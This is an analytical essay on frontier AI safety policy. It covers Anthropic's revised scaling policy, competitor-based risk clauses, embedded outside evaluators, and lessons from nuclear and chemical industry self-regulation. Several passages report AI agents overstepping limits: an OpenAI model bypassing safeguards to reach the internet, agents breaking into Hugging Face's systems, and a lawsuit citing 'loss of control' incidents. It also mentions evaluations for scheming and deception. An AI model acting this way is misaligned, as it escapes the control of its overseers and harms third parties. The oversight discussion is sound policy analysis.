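It seems right that an unconditional promise can make the world less safe, since a careful company could sometimes do more good by staying at the frontier, as in one case in the example above. But this is a weak conclusion, and it has force only for precautions so expensive that they threaten a company's place there. Anthropic itself reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. The argument is also an awkward reason for replacing the old policy, which was never strictly unconditional because it already had an escape clause for careless rivals.

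### Marginal risk

Companies that don't want to pause alone often appeal to marginal risk, saying that their own model adds little to the danger. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure. Catastrophes are rare, so it is usually easier to say whether a model makes one more likely than to estimate how likely one is overall.

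The answer depends on what a developer compares its new model with. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model. Other industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

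By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors, some in an explicit clause and others only by allowing the comparison.

| Company | How rivals' models could affect its decisions, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small |
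| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may reduce security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
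| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic has since replaced its clause with the scenarios in version 3.0.

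Read literally, Meta's test has an odd consequence when two models are equally dangerous. Suppose a terrorist could build the same weapon with help from either Company A's model or Company B's. The test would count neither model as critical, because the attack would still be possible if only one were withheld, even though withholding both would prevent it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

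### When would the total risk stay the same?

A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's usually assumes that the rival has already done the damage. To know this, it must find out whether the rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues think a company could easily get both wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold. It would know much less about a rival's model. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do, and some keep their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that its competitor is careless.

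Even with perfect information, Williams and colleagues argue, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only under certain conditions:

- **Awareness.** Would-be attackers already know about the rival's risky model. They may not, and might use a more famous model instead.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to the risky model without much trouble. This is often true, but an open-weight model may need more computing power or technical skill than a chatbot.
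- **No complementarities.** The two models are no more useful together than separately. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

Other dangers grow with the number of people or models involved. If a chatbot sometimes encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, a second unsafe chatbot puts more users at risk. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding another like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Escaped models might also share code or make each other's behavior worse. So the claim that "the risk exists anyway" is most convincing when a crime needs only one capable model and criminals can easily get it. It is much weaker for accidents and loss of control.

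### How small steps add up

Competitor clauses can weaken safety standards even if every company applies them honestly. One careless developer might suddenly lead the others to lower their safeguards, since each can cite it as a justification. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody notices how far the total has risen.

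Suppose each decision raises the tolerated risk by 10%, and the next company takes the new level as its baseline. After ten decisions, an industry that began by tolerating a yearly risk of 1% would tolerate 1.1<sup>10</sup> times as much, or about 2.6%, though every company could truthfully say it had raised the level it found by only 10%.

The moving baseline causes this result. If every company had to stay within 10% of the level of risk tolerated in 2023, the limit would remain 1.1%, however many companies made decisions. A fixed baseline may become irrelevant as AI changes, but it would at least make the industry notice when it was asking the public to accept more risk than before.

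OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer makes a sudden collapse in safety standards less likely, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the least careful company keeps lowering its standards, OpenAI could lower its own too while remaining more protective.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument that rivals would carry on regardless is a version of an old excuse, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A scientist who takes a job in weapons research may say that somebody else would do the work anyway. Glover distinguishes this from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

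Glover answers the claim that a very small contribution to harm doesn't matter by imagining a hundred armed bandits who come to a village at lunchtime. On one visit, each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. On the next, each takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager. The villagers go just as hungry both times. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody could detect that share. The same reasoning applies to ten companies that each raise the tolerated risk by a tenth.

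It doesn't refute the claim about replacement. If a substitute took the place of the bandit who stayed at home, the villagers would lose just as many beans. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to accept the excuse when the substitute would do exactly the same thing. But this is rarely certain. A replacement may be slower or less skilled, and a refusal may encourage other people to refuse. Three months after the label, the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude.

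Another reply doesn't depend on results. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie will prevail anyway. On this view, a developer that releases a dangerous model has done something wrong, whatever its rivals would have released. But if staying in the industry really would prevent deaths, a company that leaves may be putting its wish to avoid doing wrong ahead of other people's safety.

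Courts have also sometimes rejected this excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, every operator would still be liable, because otherwise the victim could recover no damages.

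The scientist's excuse is that his taking the job makes no difference, which is true if someone just as harmful would take it instead. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that its presence makes the outcome better. To support this, it needs evidence that it is safer than the companies that would replace it, or that it changes how they behave.

### The broken promise

Even if pausing alone would be a mistake, Anthropic may have done wrong by abandoning a promise that others had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, the main defender of the change, led the work on version 3.0 but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

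Karnofsky argues that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the declaration would oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. According to Williams and Freund, this could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky also thinks companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well. Some of the old safeguards may not be achievable. A report by the research organization RAND, which Anthropic cites, says that security against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible".

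Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They were quite negative about the change at first, but came to prefer the open approach.

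Critics often accept much of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, rather than changing them just before a release. But he argues that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them made future trust harder among laboratories and between laboratories and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise.

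This position is consistent. A man who promises to lend a friend his car may then need it to take somebody to hospital. He is right to break the promise, but he still owes the friend an apology and perhaps the bus fare. If he should have known he would need the car, he was also wrong to make the promise.

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, though Anthropic can point out that it always openly reserved the right to change the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi recalls that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had sharply rebuked people who doubted that the company was committed to pausing. Hubinger later said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. People deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic could reasonably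 have believed the commitment was stronger than that.

The damage may extend beyond those people. A promise to hold back if others do is useful only if the others believe it, so a company that wants to solve a collective action problem needs a reputation for keeping its word. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra in return. That would make the original problem worse.

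Anthropic could repair some of this by making promises that don't depend on what its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability.

thezvi also fears that, under the new reasoning, pointing to a worse competitor will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever restraint requires sacrifice. In a second post on the details, he adds that Anthropic is no longer under pressure to stay physically able to pause, so it may not be ready when it wants to. He would say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made an important sacrifice to do so.

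### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic has since delayed a model without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. According to Scripps News, Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff onto safety and security work. It is also setting up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

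Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, it will not use the model for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

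The delay doesn't contradict the argument for version 3.0. That argument is against promising to pause regardless of what others do, and a company may still choose to pause when it judges the consequences acceptable. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely.

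But the delay does count against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from the argument, that no company can hold back alone and stay competitive. The best open-weight models appear to be half a year behind the frontier in cyber skills. If their developers kept up their pace and the six-week delay carried through to the finished model, Anthropic would lose nearly a quarter of its lead over them. Its closest American rivals could gain more, because they are not as far behind. Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to the delay's effect on the company, because AI stocks have been falling generally.

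OpenAI's delay in September is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A company in that position has urgent reasons of its own to stop, including the risk of another breach. Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay.

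OpenAI's pause also came first, so it can't have been a response to Anthropic's. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. This shows that the two companies have similar concerns, but proposing limits is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying work. A rival would match Anthropic only by putting off work that it was otherwise ready to start. If rivals instead kept to their schedules and took Anthropic's customers, that would support the warning in version 3.0. Even then, six weeks might be too short to show what a year-long pause would do.

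## Can one company make its rivals safer by example and by sharing?

Anthropic's six-week delay would do more good if other companies copied it. Amodei thinks rivals do copy responsible practices, often for commercial reasons. Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of raising rivals' safety standards through example and competition depends on his being right.

### How the race to the top works

Amodei explains the mechanism with an example from recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

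This can work even if the rivals don't care about safety, because Company B copies Company A to stop losing people it wants to hire. But B gains by copying X only if that costs less than losing those people. Suppose X costs B $10 million a year, and each researcher it loses costs it $2 million. B then gains by copying X if it would otherwise lose more than five researchers a year. If X costs $1 billion, as a long delay to a new model might, B would have to lose more than 500.

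Candidates can also judge B only by what they can see. If publishing an impressive policy would cost $1 million and carrying it out would cost another $9 million, B may be tempted to stop at publishing. Candidates with friends inside B would probably notice, but most customers wouldn't.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his example. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic Amodei describes but worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Better evidence would be a rival that adopted a burdensome practice soon after Anthropic did, with no law or scandal to explain the change, and kept it when it became inconvenient.

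A company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low and because, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can also influence the others. To answer him, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence Anthropic gains by leading is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

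### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a better test than recruiting stories because their dates are public. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a first version of its own framework late that year, and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since done the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025, up from three in METR's first comparison in August 2024.

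These dates suggest that Anthropic's example may explain the first two imitators, but that the Seoul commitments had more to do with the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, also dates the wider spread to after the companies signed those commitments. METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023, but Anthropic was the first company to try it. That still helped, because governments could more easily ask for a kind of document that three leading developers had already written.

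A promise at a summit had limits too. On METR's count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing after nineteen months.

Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large frontier developers to publish a framework, so having one is no longer evidence that a developer is copying anyone. Anthropic also says that the principles behind voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform these laws. This is plausible, and if true, a company's example may do more by giving legislators something to copy than by shaming competitors. But public alarm about AI was also growing, and legislators might have demanded something similar anyway.

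### Copying the document and copying the safeguard

A rival that publishes a framework has copied a document. METR compared what the twelve documents contain:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security to prevent theft of the weights | 11 |
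| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises some oversight and some protection against misuse. Fewer commit to halting development or to testing thoroughly enough to find a model's full abilities, which are among the promises most likely to require a sacrifice. Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The policy of xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, lacks three. No Chinese company is on the list.

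METR records whether a policy includes an element, not how strict that element is, and the policies differ a good deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover AI that automates AI research, while Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focuses on problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological danger against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, while some other developers use one that changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

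There is less evidence that rivals copy the safeguards themselves. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says some other companies have since added similar classifiers. If so, they have copied a working safeguard as well as a document, but one that Anthropic had already found affordable.

A thorough policy does not guarantee a safe company, either. OpenAI's policy has all nine elements, but its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, describing the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on that claim yet.

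Anthropic wrote the first of these policies, and even how it applies its own is open to dispute. METR had access to the company's private data and still couldn't settle whether its models had crossed the automated-research threshold. A reader comparing published policies therefore has little chance of knowing whether two companies apply them equally strictly.

### What Anthropic said had not worked

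In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether the policy had had the effects it expected. It thought the policy had made its own staff build better safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards.

Anthropic was disappointed with the rest. Its test results had been too ambiguous to build much consensus about the risks among other companies and governments. It had hoped that by the time models needed safeguards too demanding for one company, governments would see the danger and help coordinate the work. But governments had acted slowly, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

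On this account, rivals copied the form of the policy without adopting Anthropic's view of the danger. The race to the top was never meant to produce such agreement, since it works through staff and customers. But agreement matters more as safeguards become expensive, because a company that adopted a policy to attract recruits has no obvious reason to give up $1 billion for it.

METR's later work may have had more success. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's November report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for regulation of recursive self-improvement. Evidence from an outside body may persuade people who would discount the same evidence from Anthropic.

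### What a company can give away

A company can also make safety cheaper for its rivals. The simplest way is to publish its safety research, which any developer can use without paying to repeat the work. The company that publishes loses some of its advantage, especially if customers chose it for its safety.

Other developers can use a shared tool more easily than a paper. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free set of tests that works on any large language model. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the tested model might deceive someone, flatter a user or help with a harmful request. Another model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had already done much of the work for its own models. It has since donated the project. But a developer that runs Petri and finds a problem must still decide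 whether to fix it.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to help each other more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results in August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI's tests included jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). A rival's tests may expose faults that a developer's own tests miss, and the developer finds it harder to dismiss faults that a competitor has published.

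Each company put in staff time and accepted the risk of embarrassment. But they tested only models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not stop a dangerous release. OpenAI noted that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, resisted misuse better and was less prone to flattery and making things up. It didn't claim that Anthropic's findings had caused the improvement.

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a place to exchange information about threats. Its report on safety frameworks describes forums where developers can voluntarily disclose problems to one another, and workshops with outside experts. If one developer discovers a new way of extracting weapons advice from its model, it can privately warn another, which can then check its own model before criminals learn the method. The first developer loses little beyond having to admit a weakness to its competitors, and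 it can keep quiet if the admission would be too damaging. But when the Forum published the report, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Z.ai were not members, so a warning that stayed within the Forum would not have reached them.

Early access for defenders, which Anthropic offered with Claude Mythos Preview, helps even if no rival changes its behaviour, because a repaired program is harder to attack with any model, including one from Z.ai. Anthropic gave up sales to the customers it excluded. The benefit depends on defenders finishing their repairs before open-weight models catch up, and on the right people having access. Hugging Face lacked access when it had to investigate its own breach, and the open model it used, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped it more than the models of Z.ai's more cautious competitors.

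### Embedded evaluators

The newest test of the race to the top is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and within a day Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October by giving this kind of access to a team from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto their findings.

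OpenAI announced its programme with four organizations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which developers didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

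The evaluators have published some of their terms, so it is possible to compare them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
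| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | OpenAI must approve the employees, or be told before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No results about internal-only models; OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information |

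Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but a short review of selected material is still not what Altman promised.

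Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and decides which of its employees they may talk to. It adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed this autumn, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

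OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether OpenAI is getting closer to keeping its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but agrees that it falls short of what OpenAI promised.

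Anthropic's arrangements with reviewers are also uneven. It has three tiers of access, and only METR is known to be in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic, like OpenAI, sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though it became more open as the talks went on. Even *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days after Anthropic's announcement, came under older terms that let the company block publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

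Both companies choose their own evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators choose a bank's examiners.

Anthropic's example probably influenced the wording of Altman's promise, which came so soon after Amodei's. But OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face, and it says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic may have set the standard by which people judge OpenAI, while other pressures led OpenAI to start its programme.

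That standard has already been useful because the assessors published their terms, which let critics identify the gap between promise and practice within a day or so. Outsiders can rarely find such a gap when the safeguard is inside a company's software. If candidates start asking OpenAI why its evaluators can't read internal messages, Amodei's mechanism will apply to a specific practice.

### Secrets and uninterested rivals

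Some of the evidence that would help outsiders judge a company's safety would also help rivals build more capable models. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

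Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Redaction therefore served both Anthropic's interests and the public's, and outsiders can't tell which was the reason for each redaction. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

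Even the published conclusion may encourage competitors. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Rivals may take this as proof that automating research speeds up development, even if regulators take it as a warning.

Similar worries limit what evaluators can share between companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other developers. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These rules protect secrets, but they may also prevent an evaluator who sees a good safeguard at one company from describing it to another.

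Sharing safety methods can also speed up capabilities. Goodfire's tools for looking inside a model are meant to make it safer, but a developer that can debug its training runs more easily may also produce a more capable model. A company deciding whether to share a method has to consider who will use it and whether they will use it mainly for safety. Sharing a filter that blocks weapons advice is easier to justify than sharing a better way of training models, because a rival gains little from the filter except safety.

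Companies have sometimes shared information that is valuable to competitors. OpenAI, for example, has released the perplexity figures it promised, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. But the figures are unlikely to lead to shared thresholds unless other developers publish their own.

Some rivals will take no interest. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may still copy a practice to keep its staff, which is the appeal of the race to the top. But that pressure is weak on a developer that hires in a different labour market and whose users mainly want a cheap model they can alter, and weaker still on a military laboratory with no customers to lose. Such developers might use a free tool if it saved them work, but they have little reason to accept a six-week delay because Anthropic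 did.

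## Have companies in other dangerous industries taken charge of one another's safety?

A company has more reason to worry about a careless rival if an accident at the rival would damage the company's own business. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers were both in this position, and both set up joint safety schemes. The nuclear scheme is widely admired, but the evidence on the chemical one is much less favorable.

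### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry. Utility shares fell, and regulators had approved no new American plant by the time Barnett and King wrote *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). INPO's founding chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The main study of the institute, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), echoes his phrase in its title.

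The Price-Anderson Act also ties the operators together financially by making them all contribute if the damage from one plant's accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO far above the government's regulator, calls this a "suicide pact".

INPO inspects every plant, and its inspectors include experienced operators who know where problems tend to lie. It was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years when a federal commission looked at it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO also accredits training and analyses mishaps so that one plant can learn from another's, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains.

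After inspecting a plant, INPO rates it and shows the rating to the chief executives of the other operators, but not to the public. An executive whose plant does badly must then face people who understand the rating and might have to help pay for an accident there. The secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the inspectors' work.

INPO's members face harsher penalties than embarrassment. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO can also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a reactor. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In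 one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Each operator is still responsible for its own plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* quotes an executive at GPU, which owned Three Mile Island, who wrote after the accident that this responsibility "cannot be delegated away and is not diminished by regulation".

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had done a great deal to transform nuclear safety. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. That record makes a very high risk implausible, but it can't show whether INPO halved a risk that was already low. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of melting down in any year, the chance of no meltdowns would be 0.999<sup>4000</sup>, or about 2%. At 1 in 10,000 it would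 be 67%, and at 1 in 20,000 it would be 82%.

Smaller incidents are a better guide because they happen more often. American plants reported near-record performance in 2005 on measures such as worker safety and unplanned automatic shutdowns, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Energy Industry Maintains Near-Record Levels of Safety and Operating Performance*. But INPO analyses this data itself, and the results don't show why the plants did well. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and to the tougher regulation that followed the accident.

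These causes are hard to separate because there are no non-members to compare. INPO says that every organization licensed to build or run an American nuclear plant has remained a member. New companies may change that. In April 2026, Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups were balking at joining. A startup with no working reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than INPO's founders had. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO has been trying to accommodate newcomers, many of which already belong to its programme for suppliers.

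### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a worse disaster in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care.

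Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no specific targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

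King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure alone was enough to reduce pollution. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and classed facilities that emitted more than predicted as poor performers.

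Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known. They reported higher emissions than similar firms that stayed out, though this may be because they reported more carefully. Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members.

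### Why weak performers join

Suppose membership of a safety scheme is worth $5 million to a firm, because neighbours and regulators trust members more. Dues and paperwork cost $1 million, and cleaning up a dirty factory costs another $10 million. If nobody inspects the factory, a dirty firm gains $4 million by joining and changing nothing, but loses $6 million by joining and cleaning up. The scheme therefore attracts firms with something to hide, which economists call adverse selection, and lets members neglect safety once they have joined, which they call moral hazard.

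Inspection and expulsion would remove the reward for pretending. But the dirty firm would then stay out rather than clean up, unless membership was worth more than $11 million. INPO seems to have solved this problem through insurance. An operator that can't insure its plant has no business, so membership is worth more than almost any repair would cost.

In 2005, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program began requiring certification by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. There may still have been effects too small to detect, but certifying that a firm has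 a management system does not necessarily make its factories cleaner.

Before certification began, the programme may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution. Firms choose whether to join, so simple comparisons between members and non-members are misleading. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) addresses this by using regulatory pressure over pollution as a factor that pushed firms to join without itself affecting accidents. By this method, membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

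One plausible reason is that a firm pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, so it may welcome a rival's advice on preventing explosions even if nobody forces it to follow that advice. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. If the same incentives apply in AI, developers will probably be more willing to copy a technique that stops an agent from wrecking their own systems than one that protects strangers.

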